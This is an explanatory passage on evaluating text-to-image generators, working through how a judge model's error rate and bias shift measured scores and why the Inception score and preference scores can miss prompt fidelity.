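Suppose generator A meets 70% of the requirements in its captions and generator B meets 80%. A judge answers 92% of questions correctly, whichever generator produced the image. A's measured score is $0.7 \times 0.92 + 0.3 \times 0.08$, or 66.8%, and B's is 75.2%. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 10 points to 8.4, but B still scores higher, and more images make the result more certain.

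If the judge recognises only 80% of the details that B gets right, perhaps because B draws objects from unusual angles, B's score falls to 65.6% and the ranking is wrong. Testing more images can't correct this bias, but comparing the judge's answers with a sample of human answers can reveal it, which is how Kamath and colleagues found the drift in GenEval.

The Inception score uses an image classifier to rate how clear and varied a model's images are, without comparing them to the text. Two models whose images are equally clear and varied therefore get the same score, even if only one draws what the text describes. Checking the classifier's labels may not reveal this problem, because every label may be correct.

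Preference scores do take the prompt into account, but it is hard to tell how much the prompt affects them. Scoring the same images again with shuffled prompts would help show this. A good score should drop sharply, but one that does could still miss the mistakes of current generators, which are often as small as one wrong number or position.
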